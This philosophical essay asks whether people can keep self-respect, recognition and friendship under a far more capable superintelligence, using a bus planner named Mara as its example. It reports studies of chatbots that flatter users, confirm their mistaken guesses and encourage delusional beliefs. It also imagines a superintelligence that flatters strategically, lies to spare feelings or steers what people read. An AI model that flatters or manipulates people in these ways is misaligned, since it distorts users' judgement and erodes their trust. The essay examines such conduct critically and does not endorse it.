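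The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dilemma and read an AI's response. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the published version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers more than 2,400 participants. People who talked to the flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the comparison model in the first type of experiment had instructions to be critical but polite. Some of the difference in that type of experiment may therefore come from the criticism rather than the flattery.

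*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which talking to a flattering chatbot led people to rate themselves further above average on several desirable traits. Participants also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so people who try to guard against flattery by looking for an impartial judge may end up choosing a flatterer.

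A chatbot can have this effect without paying any compliments. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a rule about numbers. Suppose someone sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses that each number must be two more than the last, when the real rule is only that the numbers must go up. If a chatbot then offers 10, 12, 14, which fits both rules, she becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. An example like 3, 7, 50 would have shown her the mistake.

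The chatbot draws its examples *d* from *p(d | h\*)*, the distribution that the user's own hypothesis *h\** predicts, rather than from the process that generates them. Even a rational user will become too confident if she takes the examples for an unbiased sample. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot inflated confidence and prevented discovery about as much as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences that fitted the real rule did better. The superintelligence could mislead Mara in the same way by answering her questions about a route only with examples of passengers who liked it.

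In the worst cases, the praise is extravagant. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which users developed delusional beliefs. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and one told a user that an idea was the sort of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". These conversations aren't typical, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots say such things to other users.

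Many users notice milder flattery and find it irritating, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Only about 0.26% of users in that study raised the worry that flattery gives people an inflated view of themselves, though others may have had this problem without mentioning it. *A bridge, not a destination*, an analysis of YouTube comments, quotes someone whose chatbot kept saying how rare their emotional maturity was. The user asked it, "Is it really that rare? Or are you just massaging my ego?" The question was sensible, but a sycophantic chatbot could have answered it with another compliment.

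People may keep returning to a flattering AI even when they notice the flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering AI. It found a gap between what they said they wanted from AI and what the flattering AI gave them. By the end, they were still nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family.

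### A judge with power

Experiments with chatbots give Mara good reason to be suspicious of friendly machines, but a superintelligence need not share their faults. Its makers might have rewarded it for accuracy, so that it praised only good routes. Or it might flatter her far more skilfully than any present system. Today's users can often spot flattery because it is indiscriminate, but a better flatterer would sometimes criticise Mara's timetable so that she believed its later compliments.

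She might also react differently to the word "AI". The people in the label experiments grew up without talking machines, and many doubted that a chatbot could care about anyone. Someone who had dealt with a superintelligence since childhood might trust its sympathy more than a stranger's. That would change how its regard felt to her, but it wouldn't show whether the superintelligence was conscious or would ever concede an argument to her.

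The chatbots in these studies also had no power over the participants, who could close the window at any time. The researchers mostly asked people how they felt, or how they rated themselves and their conduct, which is weak evidence of whether they felt secure in their right to object. An experiment closer to Mara's situation would let an AI decide something that mattered to the participants, such as their pay. Some people would get a compliment but no way to appeal. Others would get no compliment, but the AI would have to correct their pay if they showed that it had made a mistake. The researchers could then give everyone a new grievance against a different authority and see which group was more willing to complain.

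## Could people's recognition of one another be enough?

Mara may decide that she can do without the superintelligence's good opinion. She has colleagues who know how a hard winter disrupts a timetable, neighbours who ride her buses, and a choir she has sung with for years. They all live under the same ruler as she does, and they can answer her back. If they respect her and she respects them, it isn't obvious that her self-respect also needs the superintelligence's regard.

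### One association each

The American political philosopher John Rawls gives good reason to take this idea seriously. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls self-respect perhaps the most important of the primary goods, the things any rational person wants whatever else she wants. He defines it as the conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to do so. To have this conviction, a person needs a plan that uses her abilities in an interesting way, and she needs people she esteems to appreciate what she does.

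On Rawls's view, this doesn't favour the gifted, because most people need only one association whose members affirm what they do. The members need not be good at it by anyone else's standards. Similarly, people with no musical ability don't try to be musicians and feel no shame about it. Mara's choir never set out to sing better than a machine, so it loses nothing if a machine does.

Rawls adds that an association is enough only if its members also live as equal citizens. He prefers to base people's status on equal rights because everyone can have the same liberties at once. If status depended on being richer than others, one person could rise only by lowering someone else's status. Someone who accepted less than equal liberty would publicly take an inferior rank, which Rawls calls "humiliating and destructive of self-esteem".

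Rawls uses "self-respect" and "self-esteem" interchangeably, but his two social supports have different effects. The choir mainly gives Mara what Honneth calls self-esteem, because it shows her that her singing is worth something. Equal citizenship gives her what Honneth calls self-respect, because it lets her make claims on people who have never heard her sing.

People under a superintelligence could still be one another's equals as citizens. The courts would enforce Mara's contract with a plumber as readily as anyone else's, and no human would outrank her. The humiliation Rawls describes comes from ranking below one's fellow citizens, so perhaps nobody would suffer it if the superintelligence ruled them all alike. But Rawls also says that people want to control the rules they live under, directly or through representatives. Excluding everyone equally from making the rules wouldn't satisfy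 that wish.

Rawls considers a society that manages without equal liberty. In a feudal or caste system, people compare themselves only with others of their own rank, and religion may teach that everyone is "equally noble in the eyes of providence". He objects that this comfort depends on the false belief that the ranks are part of a fixed natural order, when people can change their institutions. His objection is weaker in Mara's case because the superintelligence really is more able than she is, and if nobody can remove it, people would be right to think the arrangement fixed. They would be wrong only if they concluded that it was entitled to rule. Someone who knows she can't remove a ruler may still deny its right to rule, and then the feudal comfort doesn't help her.

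### Servants of the same God

Religious believers have long combined submission to a vastly superior being with respect for one another. In lecture notes on Hegel, Brandom (2013) explains how a congregation might do this. Its members recognise each other as people who serve and worship, and they show their commitment by giving up private interests for norms they share. Hegel calls this relation trust. Each member finds his sense of himself confirmed in another, who he knows shares his purpose. This doesn't require God to do anything, so it could work in a congregation even if nobody answered its prayers.

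On Brandom's reading, Hegel goes further and holds that believers are in fact venerating the community they have created. They are right to build this community but misunderstand it, because they don't see that its norms get some of their authority from the believers themselves. Most believers would reject this account of God, but they could still accept the account of how members of a congregation recognise each other.

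The planners who work for the superintelligence could form a community of this kind. They might cover each other's shifts, train newcomers and take pride in a service they all put before their own convenience. But Hegel's believers have some authority over their norms without noticing it, while the planners may have none, because the superintelligence is a separate being that issues the timetable. A congregation that comes to think the Sabbath allows for more rest can gradually read its scriptures that way, but if the planners came to think drivers needed longer breaks, the next morning's schedule would still have the old ones.

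It also matters what the members recognise each other as. If the planners respect one another as loyal servants, a planner who refuses an order might lose her colleagues' respect just when she most needs it.

### Free in fetters

The Stoics, a school of philosophers in ancient Greece and Rome, thought that a wise person's freedom depended on nobody else. Epictetus, who was born a slave, said that a tyrant could chain his leg but that not even Zeus could overpower his will. The emperor Marcus Aurelius admired him and tried to live by the same philosophy. Hegel discusses the Stoics immediately after the master and servant in *The Phenomenology of Mind*, and says they aimed to be free "on the throne as well as in fetters". He argues that a person who is thinking deals only with her own ideas, so it no longer matters to her who gives the orders. He thought this attitude could spread widely only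 in an age of "universal fear and bondage" that was also an age of education.

The Stoic has a strong argument if Laitinen is right that people have standing before anyone recognises it. Mara could then know she had standing even if everybody denied it, just as she could know a proof was correct when nobody else had followed it.

Hegel objects that the Stoics have the idea of freedom without "living freedom itself". He says that when people asked them what was good and true, they answered that it consisted in being reasonable, which doesn't tell anyone what to do. He finds their talk of wisdom and virtue elevating but soon tedious. This is unfair to Epictetus, who gave plenty of practical advice about how to behave as a brother, a son or a town councillor. Hegel could answer that Epictetus took these roles from the society around him, not from pure thought.

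The objection is more serious when it concerns standing, because standing is authority in relation to other people. Mara may be certain that she is entitled to object, but to use that authority she needs someone to object to. Some Stoics did use their authority, but they too needed other people to address. Epictetus praised the senator Helvidius Priscus, who had the courage to insist on speaking his mind in the Senate against the emperor Vespasian's wishes and died for his defiance.

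A superintelligence might also be able to influence people's thoughts more than a Roman emperor could. Epictetus assumed that a tyrant who controlled his body would leave his judgement alone. A ruler that chose what Mara read, and knew which arguments would persuade her, could influence her judgement too, even though she was supposed to be free there.

### Another world's tape

The sociologist and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois wrote about keeping one's self-respect among people who withhold their respect. In *The Souls of Black Folk*, Du Bois (1903) remembers a game at his New England school in which the children exchanged visiting cards. A girl new to the school refused his card with a glance, and he realised that the others saw him as different. For some time he held them in contempt and enjoyed beating them in examinations and foot races. The contempt faded as he grew older, because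 they controlled the opportunities he wanted.

Du Bois called the result "double-consciousness", a term he first used in an 1897 article, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Double Consciousness*. It is the sense of always seeing oneself through other people's eyes, and of judging oneself by the standards of a world full of "amused contempt and pity". He thought that such contempt inevitably led people to doubt and disparage themselves. It also divided their efforts. A black scholar, for example, found that his white neighbours already knew what his own people needed to learn, while what he could have taught those neighbours meant nothing to his own people.

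This is one exceptional observer's testimony, but it makes the Stoic ideal seem a poor guide to how most people would fare. Mara's situation is different because the superintelligence doesn't despise her. Its kindness would remove much of the harm Du Bois describes, though she could still come to judge herself by a standard that was not her own.

Basevich, in *Self-Respect and Self-Segregation*, imagines a black pedestrian in the segregated American South who steps aside for a white one. He firmly believes in his own dignity, but he knows that standing his ground could get him killed. Basevich argues that stepping aside can itself be a way of valuing one's own life, against the many followers of Kant who think that victims of oppression have a duty to confront it, or at least that confronting it is always good. Stepping aside still injures the pedestrian, because he can't act in public on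 what he believes about himself, and over the years he may become apathetic. Basevich thinks that a man who sets out to prove his excellence to white people suffers a similar injury, since both men have to treat whites "as the arbiters of value". Mara would be closer to the second man if she planned every route with the superintelligence's praise in mind.

### Erect in a mud-puddle

By 1934 Du Bois had lost much of his hope that white Americans would change. He urged black Americans to build up their own schools, businesses and associations in the meantime. He wrote in *Counsels of Despair* that it was better to "stand erect in a mud-puddle" than to "lick boots in a parlor". The proposal led him to resign from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which he had helped to found.

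He was proposing something like Rawls's single association on a very large scale, and he thought he could show that it worked. In *Segregation in the North*, he claimed that Washington's segregated schools sent ten times as many black students to college as New York's mixed schools did. Washington also had a black university and a large black middle class, so the schools may not explain the whole difference. But it is plausible that a child learns more from teachers who expect her to succeed than among classmates who kick her.

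The minister Francis Grimke thought that Du Bois had disqualified himself as a leader. In *Segregation*, Grimke called separation "a badge of inferiority" and argued that self-respect required people to oppose it. Grimke meant separation that white people imposed, and Du Bois agreed that this was evil. Du Bois thought separation was evil even when people chose it, but he believed that black Americans would lose their self-respect without it.

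Du Bois never suggested that these institutions could replace political power. In another article from 1934, also called *Segregation*, he described cooperation among black people as the way to their emancipation. Three decades earlier he had written that they needed the vote "in sheer self-defence", because nothing else would save them from a second slavery. A school that convinced a child she counted still couldn't stop a sheriff from arresting her father. The state also set the school's funding, and Du Bois noted that its teachers worked for starvation wages.

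Recognition among peers can therefore sustain people's sense of their own worth and give them standing to make claims on one another, without giving them any say over the power that rules them. Mara's choir can elect her treasurer and demand to see the accounts, but if the superintelligence decides to demolish the hall where they rehearse, the choir can only ask it to reconsider.

### Protest without hope

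People who have no say can still protest, though some have thought it undignified. Boxill (1976), in *Self-Respect and Protest*, discusses a dispute between Du Bois and the educator Booker T. Washington. Washington accepted that protest sometimes improves matters, but he thought that people who kept protesting when they could do nothing decisive about a wrong were relying on others' sympathy and would do better to keep quiet and wait for their chance. Du Bois denied that protest was a plea for sympathy. He believed that people who never openly expressed their outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against injustice in other ways.

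Boxill sides with Du Bois, arguing that people have reason to protest both to show that they respect themselves and to know that they do. The second reason is a good answer to the Stoic. Someone who obeys politely for twenty years, while privately insisting that she is anybody's equal, behaves exactly like someone who has stopped believing it. After a while she may not be sure whether she still believes it herself. Dixon (2022), in *Self-Respect & The Obligation to Resist Oppression*, similarly objects that purely mental resistance gives people no evidence that they value themselves properly.

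Protest isn't the only evidence, and Basevich's pedestrian shows why it would be cruel to demand it from everyone. He might learn that he still respected himself from how he spoke to his children that evening, or from what he said at church. Friends can supply some evidence too, since they may remember what a person was like before she learned to keep quiet.

Mara could protest in complete safety, so she wouldn't have the pedestrian's reason for silence. But she would also learn less from protesting, because a complaint that is easy to make may come from conviction or from habit, and the superintelligence would listen patiently to either. She would learn more by complaining when it was inconvenient, for example when the neighbours were pleased with the closure and wanted her to drop the subject.

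Protest, unlike private certainty, addresses a demand to the ruler and lets other people hear it. If two hundred residents tell the superintelligence that it has no right to close the depot without their consent, they affirm one another's standing as well as their own. Boxill's argument explains why their protest is worthwhile even if the depot closes the same day, but protesting doesn't give them a vote on the closure.

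### When the ruler knows the neighbours better

Rawls holds that appreciation supports people when it comes from others they esteem. This support could weaken even if no one quarrelled, because people had found a better judge.

Suppose Mara's colleague Tomas is right about bus routes 70% of the time, the superintelligence is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Mara thinks her new route is equally likely to be good or bad. If the superintelligence calls it good, she can be 99% sure it is. If Tomas agrees, her confidence rises only to about 99.6%. If the superintelligence calls the route bad and Tomas calls it good, the chance that it is good is about 2%. His opinion barely changes her confidence in either case, and he may notice that she has stopped asking for it.

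A group of colleagues could do better. If six people as reliable as Tomas each judged the route separately and all liked it, they would outweigh the superintelligence's verdict against it, and the chance that the route was good would be about 62%. But they would have to decide before hearing that verdict. If they all consulted the superintelligence first, Mara would only hear its judgement repeated.

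Some esteem isn't a forecast that a better judge could correct. The woman next to Mara in the choir, for example, enjoys singing with her. Respect should be even safer, because it doesn't depend on merit. Yet people could damage it by consulting the superintelligence about each other's complaints. Suppose a neighbour asks Mara to stop parking across his gate, and she won't discuss it until the superintelligence has told her whether he has a point. He is entitled to a hearing from her even if he turns out to be wrong. If everyone in the town behaved as she did, they might treat each other very fairly, but they would have stopped answering to one another, even though the ruler had taken nothing from them.

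People could try to prevent this by agreeing not to ask a superintelligence for its judgment. Rawls thought that self-respect in a just society rests on a "democracy in judging each other's aims", in which citizens decline to rank one another's ways of life. A superintelligence that could produce such a ranking would give them a new reason to decline. Chess players already do something similar when they talk through a game before checking it with a computer. Such an agreement would be much harder to keep when a parent wanted to know which neighbour to trust with a child.

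## Can people be friends or partners with a far more capable being?

After years of evening talks with the superintelligence, Mara may think of it as a friend. Long before anyone imagined such an unequal friendship with a machine, philosophers argued about whether people could be friends with gods.

### Aristotle's limit

In the eighth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepts that unequal people can be friends. His examples are parents and children, older and younger people, rulers and subjects, and husbands and wives (he took it for granted that husbands were superior). Such friends don't get the same things from each other and shouldn't look for them. But affection can make up the difference if the better or more useful friend receives more love than he gives. When each is loved in proportion to his merit, this creates a kind of equality, which people consider a mark of friendship.

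Aristotle thinks a friendship can survive a good deal of inequality, but not a distance as great as a god's. In justice, he says, proportion to merit comes first and equal amounts come second, but in friendship equal amounts come first. If one person far exceeds another in virtue, wealth or anything else, the two stop being friends and don't even expect to be. His examples are kings, the wisest people and, above all, the gods. He admits that nobody can say exactly where the limit lies.

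He doesn't explain why affection can't balance the larger gap, but the reason may be arithmetic. If one friend is twice as useful as the other, he might receive twice as much affection, and two people could live with that. If the superintelligence is a million times as useful as Mara, she would have to love it a million times as much as it loves her. Either she would need to feel more love than anyone can, or it could feel almost none for her. But this is a problem only if love should be proportional to merit, and parents adore babies who have never done anything useful. The example of kings may also have more to do with power than merit, since people are careful around someone who can have them executed.

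Aristotle then raises a puzzle. Friends wish each other the greatest goods, and being a god would be among the greatest, but anyone whose friend became a god would lose him. He answers that wishing a friend well for his own sake means wishing him well as the sort of being he is, so we wish him the best that a human can have. (Perhaps not all of it, he adds, since everyone wishes good for himself most of all.)

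Mara would face this puzzle if the superintelligence had started as a simple timetable assistant that she argued with over lunch, and its makers had improved it every few months. Should she have hoped that the next upgrade would succeed? Aristotle's answer wouldn't help her much, because it isn't clear what sort of being a program is, or whether it remains the same sort after an upgrade.

### Friendship with God

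The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas learned most of what he knew about friendship from Aristotle, but the Gospel of John gave him a reason to reject Aristotle's limit on how unequal friends can be. In it, Jesus tells his disciples that he will call them friends and no longer servants. In *Whether charity is friendship?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that charity, the love that unites people with God, is a friendship. Loving wine or a horse isn't friendship, because we love them for our own benefit. Friends must wish each other well, love each other and share something. Aquinas says that humans have no fellowship with God in their bodily life, but that God shares his happiness with them, and a friendship can rest on that. He thinks this friendship is imperfect now and will be complete in heaven.

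*A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification* (2018) uses an imaginary woman called Catherine to explain how a person can be friends with God. She can't give God anything he lacks, but she can delight in the good he already has and want good things for the other people he loves. She can't reach this friendship by her own efforts, so God has to add the capacity for it to her nature. She then shares in his love roughly as the air shares in sunlight. This gives them a limited kind of equality, although they remain radically different.

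Some of this would apply to Mara. She could be glad that the superintelligence had cured a disease, and she could look after people it cared about. The two could also share an aim, such as getting the night-shift nurses home safely, even if they weren't equally good at arranging the bus. This is a good reply to Aristotle because it bases friendship on what the friends have in common rather than on how they compare.

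Aquinas's account of agreement between friends carries over less well. Catherine often can't know what God wants in a particular case. According to *A Thomistic Model of Friendship with God as Deification*, she can still direct her will toward God in general, and accept even a drought because she trusts that he will bring good out of it. That is reasonable if God is perfectly good. If Mara accepted the depot's closure for the same reason, she would be trusting a being that might have made a mistake.

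A superintelligence might be able to increase Mara's mental capacity until they could talk as equals, but it would then be hard to say whether it had befriended Mara or replaced her with a different, more capable person.

### The king and the maiden

Kierkegaard thought that love should not change the beloved in this way. *The God as Teacher and Saviour*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Fragments*, tells a story about a king who loves a humble maiden. No statesman dares to object, and foreign ambassadors will hurry to congratulate him, but he begins to wonder whether she could be happy. She would have to forget that he was a king and she had been a poor girl, and if she couldn't, she would have been better off in her cottage with an equal. He can't confide in his courtiers, because they would tell him he was doing her a favour for which she could never be grateful enough, and he would want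 them executed for treason against her. He would find it harder to be her benefactor than to lose her.

The king in Kierkegaard's parable could raise the girl he loves to his own position, but the new clothes and the palace would enchant her, and she would be fooling herself without suspecting it. He could appear at her cottage in his splendour, but she would forget herself in admiration, and he wants to glorify her, not himself. So he has to come down to her, because love, Kierkegaard writes, "does not alter the beloved, it alters itself." Even this doesn't quite work for a king, because his beggar's cloak is only a disguise and flutters open. Kierkegaard thinks that only God can really become a servant, going hungry and thirsty and dying.

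When a superintelligence chats with Mara in short sentences about buses, its manner is something like the beggar's cloak in Kierkegaard's story. This needn't deceive her, because she knows whom she is talking to, just as a father who crawls around the floor with his toddler isn't pretending to be a toddler. It would deceive her if it pretended to find a timetable difficult so that she could have the pleasure of solving it. To descend in Kierkegaard's sense, it would have to make itself permanently less intelligent. It might then be her friend, but it could no longer run the country's hospitals.

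The king could also abdicate, an option Kierkegaard doesn't discuss. He would still know more than the maiden about art and foreign policy, but she could turn him down without fear. Similarly, the superintelligence could give up its power to overrule Mara and stay just as clever. Weil's strong party, by contrast, keeps its power and behaves as though it had none. Kierkegaard might reply that abdication wouldn't solve the worst problem. He says the deepest unhappiness in such a love comes from the pair's failure to understand each other, and that only the superior one knows about it.

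The king also worries alone and never asks the maiden what she wants. Kierkegaard says the royal visit might have satisfied her but couldn't satisfy him. Perhaps she would have been fooling herself, but a man who wants to live with an equal shouldn't decide by himself what would make her happy.

### Teachers and pupils

The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber thought a relationship could be genuine without ever becoming equal on both sides. In *I and Thou*, he distinguishes relating to something as an It, to be experienced and used, from addressing someone as a You. In a 1957 afterword, he writes that complete mutuality between people is a grace nobody can count on, and that some I–You relationships exclude it by their nature.

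Buber's main example is a good teacher, who has to experience the lesson from the pupil's side as well as his own. Buber thinks the teaching would end or turn into friendship if the pupil also began to experience it from the teacher's side. He says the same about a therapist and a patient, and he holds that mutuality has to remain incomplete whenever one partner tries to achieve something by acting on the other. In Friedman's *Education*, this one-sidedness separates teaching from friendship, but the trust is real. The pupil relies on the teacher to be there for her, and the teacher cares about this particular child.

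Mara might have a relationship of this kind with the superintelligence. It could understand her perspective while she only dimly understood its own, without either of them pretending. Unlike most pupils and patients, though, Mara might never leave that role. The limit on mutuality in Buber's examples also comes from people's roles rather than their abilities, since one therapist can treat another. If the superintelligence stopped trying to improve Mara, Buber's reason for denying them full mutuality would no longer apply, even though the difference in ability would remain.

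He has less to offer on that difference. He describes looking into the eyes of a house cat, which seemed for a moment to ask with its glance whether it mattered to him. The contact ended almost at once. He calls relations with animals the "threshold of mutuality". Mara is well past that threshold, because she can put the question in words and remember the answer.

Buber's work in adult education is more useful here. According to Friedman, he set up an institute in Israel to train teachers for immigrant camps, and he wanted its staff to ask students genuine questions, ones to which the staff did not fully know the answers. A superintelligence that had already predicted what Mara would say about the depot would have few such questions to ask her.

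### The debate about AI friends

Philosophers who write about friendship with AI mostly have present or near-future systems in mind. In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) find no objection in principle to such friendships. They define friendship as a relationship in which a clear majority of interactions are rewarding and each party has positive intentions toward the other. Neither party has to feel anything. They point out that a stoical friend may help someone through grief better than an emotional one, and that people whose illness prevents them from feeling affection can still look after their friendships. They think some people are probably friends with chatbots already. Users of the companion app Replika pay to keep talking to it, and some feel bad about resetting it because of the effect on the chatbot.

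Three essays from a 2025 competition at Oxford take the opposite view. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, imagines a man called Ala who is kind to Pia only because knowing her raises his social status. Ala behaves like a friend but isn't one, so behaviour can be evidence of friendship but can't be what friendship consists of. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that behaviour is all we have to go on with humans too. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, answers that we also know something about what produces the behaviour. Theatregoers don't believe in an actor's grief, however well he plays it, because they know he is acting. People likewise know roughly how language models produce sentences, and the process doesn't seem likely to give rise to feelings. Ng (2025), in *The Asymmetrical Friend*,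 gives the example of sending a friend a funny video. Much of the pleasure comes from knowing why she will laugh, but an AI has never laughed or felt embarrassed, and it has no self for anyone to get to know.

All these objections concern the machine's inner life. A conscious superintelligence that cared about Mara would answer most of them, if care that engineers trained into it counts. It might never have felt embarrassed, but friends don't need to have had all the same experiences. A woman who has never been ill can be a good friend to someone who is chronically ill.

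Even if a superintelligence were conscious, the objections that come from the gap in ability would remain. Ng argues that trust between friends is precious because each has a reputation to lose and a heart that the other could break. A superintelligence that loved Mara could be hurt, as Kierkegaard's king could, but she could do it little other harm, while it could ruin her. She would be taking a risk if she told it a secret, whereas it would probably have worked out before telling her one that nothing could go wrong. Prvulovich says that we also want a friend to have singled us out and given us a special place in their world. The superintelligence might have ten million evening conversations at once. Mara could still have a special place, since a mother of six can love each child in particular, but that place would mean less if the superintelligence got on equally well with everybody.

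Klingsheim's second argument is about power. Suppose an AI called Em cares about its owner, Anya, who likes Em but decides to sell it because she wants a new car. Klingsheim argues that the capacities that would let Em be a friend would also make the sale a form of slave trading, and that an owner and a slave can have at best a badly compromised friendship. In Mara's country the positions are reversed. Nobody can sell the superintelligence, but it could move her to another town against her will. The argument applies equally here, because it depends on one party's power over what happens to the other, regardless of which is more intelligent.

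Munn and Weijers reply to worries about inequality by pointing to the real and valuable friendships between people with and without cognitive disabilities. These friendships show that a large difference in understanding doesn't prevent affection, loyalty or shared jokes, and they are a better answer to Aristotle than any argument about gods. But the disabled friend has the same rights as anybody else, so the other friend may not lock him in his room. Munn and Weijers also suggest that their theory would allow dogs and humans to be friends. If so, Mara could be the superintelligence's friend and still be under its control, like the well-loved dog whose owner pulls it back at the road.

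Prvulovich objects that even someone who lies to a friend for her own good, or forces her to do something, can meet their definition. They might answer that this would be a poor friendship, but by their own measure, friendships are stronger when the intentions are kinder and the interactions more rewarding. If the superintelligence lied to Mara about the depot roof to spare her a painful argument, and she never found out, their friendship could remain very strong by that measure.

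### Acting together

Mara could therefore have a friend in the superintelligence without having any say. A partnership looks more promising, because the philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued that doing something together gives people standing against each other. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) starts with José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops, Marta can rebuke him and demand that he carry on, while it isn't obvious that a bystander could do either. José also needs Marta's agreement to go home, unless they understood from the start that either could leave at any time, like two acquaintances who meet on Fifth Avenue and fall into step. Having the standing to rebuke someone doesn't always justify doing it, and Marta might do better to ask José whether anything is wrong.

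Gilbert explains all this by what she calls a joint commitment. Two people make one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know that this has happened. Asking "Shall we dance?" and answering "Yes, let's" is enough. They are then committed to pursuing a goal "as a body", which means acting together as a single person with that goal would. Neither can cancel the commitment alone. Marta has the authority to tell José to keep walking because she helped create the commitment she is holding him to.

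The theory doesn't require the parties to be equally able. A girl whose father is walking her to school can tell him off for stopping to chat. If Mara proposes keeping the depot open until spring and the superintelligence agrees, she has the standing to rebuke it for closing the depot in January, whether it is fond of her or contemptuous of her. It has the same standing to rebuke her if she agreed to count passengers and didn't turn up.

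Philosophers disagree about whether acting together always involves a joint commitment, and *Intuitions about joint commitment* suggests that this is because their intuitions conflict. Mara could avoid the dispute by asking for an explicit agreement, which nearly everyone accepts as a source of rights.

However, a joint commitment doesn't require much. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) says that an agreement gives each party rights whatever the circumstances in which they made it. Suppose Mara agreed to a plan because the superintelligence controlled her pension. On Gilbert's view, she would still have made an agreement, and the superintelligence could rebuke her for breaking it, though doing so might be wrong. This view is consistent, but it means that a joint commitment alone doesn't make someone a partner in a sense worth wanting. Mara must also have been able to refuse without losing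 anything she was already entitled to.

The two parties can commit to letting one of them decide. In one of Gilbert's examples, Jane tells her husband, "You decide where we go", and he says okay. Many people would happily say this to a superintelligence. But since neither party can normally cancel a joint commitment alone, Jane might need her husband's agreement to start choosing again. If Mara wants to be able to start deciding for herself again, she should say so at the beginning.

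### Serving ants

It may be hard for Mara to know which decisions to keep. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer writes short memoirs for imaginary humans whose purpose is to do what ants want. The first humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, which is just what an ant would ask for. But they never study disease, and when the colonies start dying they don't know what to do. Conitzer then gives the humans more freedom. Some get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they set up anteater farms. Others are only allowed to give advice, so they can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain a fungus to them. A third group is only allowed to do what ants could recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual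 Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and some ants end up travelling at nearly the speed of light as a result.

Conitzer asks whether people could give a superintelligence sensible instructions, but the stories also bear on partnership. Humans can use most of what they know only by going beyond the ants' ideas, and then they are no longer taking directions from the ants. The ants also can't agree to anything, so by Gilbert's standard humans working for them would never be acting together with them.

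Mara can agree to things, but a right to refuse every plan she doesn't understand could be disastrous, since she might refuse the fungicide. People usually solve this problem by separating what a plan is for from how it works. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing any chemistry if she knows why she needs it, what might go wrong and what will happen if she refuses. Mara could judge many of the superintelligence's plans this way. The method fails when she can't understand the purpose or the risks, as the ants can't understand a trip near the speed of light. She could then give only general permission, with limits.

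How often this would happen depends on the size of the gap. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully, with a lot of effort and help. He doubts the gap would be that small. He suggests that quantum physics is already close to the limits of human comprehension, and a century of work hasn't given people a good intuitive grasp of it.

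He also imagines an AI that surpasses people in everything else but can't know from its own experience what it is like to be a person. Mara could then contribute something it couldn't find out by itself, such as what it is like to wait in sleet with a pushchair. But an AI that had heard a million such descriptions might predict hers well without ever having felt cold.

### Who leads the work

Research at AI companies already shows how fast a human advantage can shrink. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research, in which Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimates Claude now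 leads 26% of its research and development. Anthropic's post that month on the pace of AI development gives that figure for August and puts the February share at under 1%. The company based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work.

Someone can lead a piece of work without having the final say over it. A junior surgeon may lead an operation while a consultant stands by with the right to take over. Anthropic's researchers are in the consultant's position. Their advantage in choosing the next experiment is shrinking, but they can stop one. Mara is in the opposite position, since she may have a good idea about the depot but no power to stop anything.

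But the consultant's position can become a formality. As the model's choices improve, a supervisor who overrules it will more often make the work worse, and she will be tempted to approve whatever it proposes. The human's better judgement is therefore a poor basis for a lasting partnership, because she would lose her role as soon as the machine's judgement matched hers.

### Partner or mascot

A football club's mascot goes to every match, and the players are fond of it, but nobody asks it about tactics or blames it for a defeat. If the superintelligence and Mara set out to plan a night bus for the hospital, the superintelligence could easily give her a role like the mascot's and call her a partner.

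To be a partner, Mara would need to make a difference to the plan, but she wouldn't have to be better than the superintelligence at anything. A couple who hire an architect can't design a house, but they can choose a garden over a third bedroom. Even if the architect has guessed their choice, she still has to wait for them to make it. Mara might likewise decide, on behalf of the residents who gave her the job, whether the bus should pass quiet houses at three in the morning or take ten minutes longer to avoid them. The superintelligence would have a real reason to ask her, because even a perfect prediction of her answer wouldn't settle the matter until she gave it.

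She would also have to be able to refuse. She could turn the project down at the start and keep her pay and her pension. Once they had agreed on a route, the superintelligence would have to persuade her before dropping a stop, even if it had thought of something better. If a bridge were about to collapse, the superintelligence would be right to divert the bus before asking her, but it would owe her an explanation, and she could insist on restoring the old route when the bridge was safe. She might leave the details of the timetable to it, as long as they had agreed that she could take back control of them and someone other than the superintelligence could make it comply.

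The superintelligence would also have to expect something of Mara. Suppose she promises to count the passengers at the hospital stop for a week, and forgets. If the superintelligence kindly tells her that it doesn't matter because it had the figures all along, it has treated her as a mascot. To treat her as a partner, it would have to leave the counting to her, accept a worse timetable if she forgot, and tell her that she had let it down. But the nurses would have to wait in the cold, so they might reasonably want a say in whether Mara gets the job.
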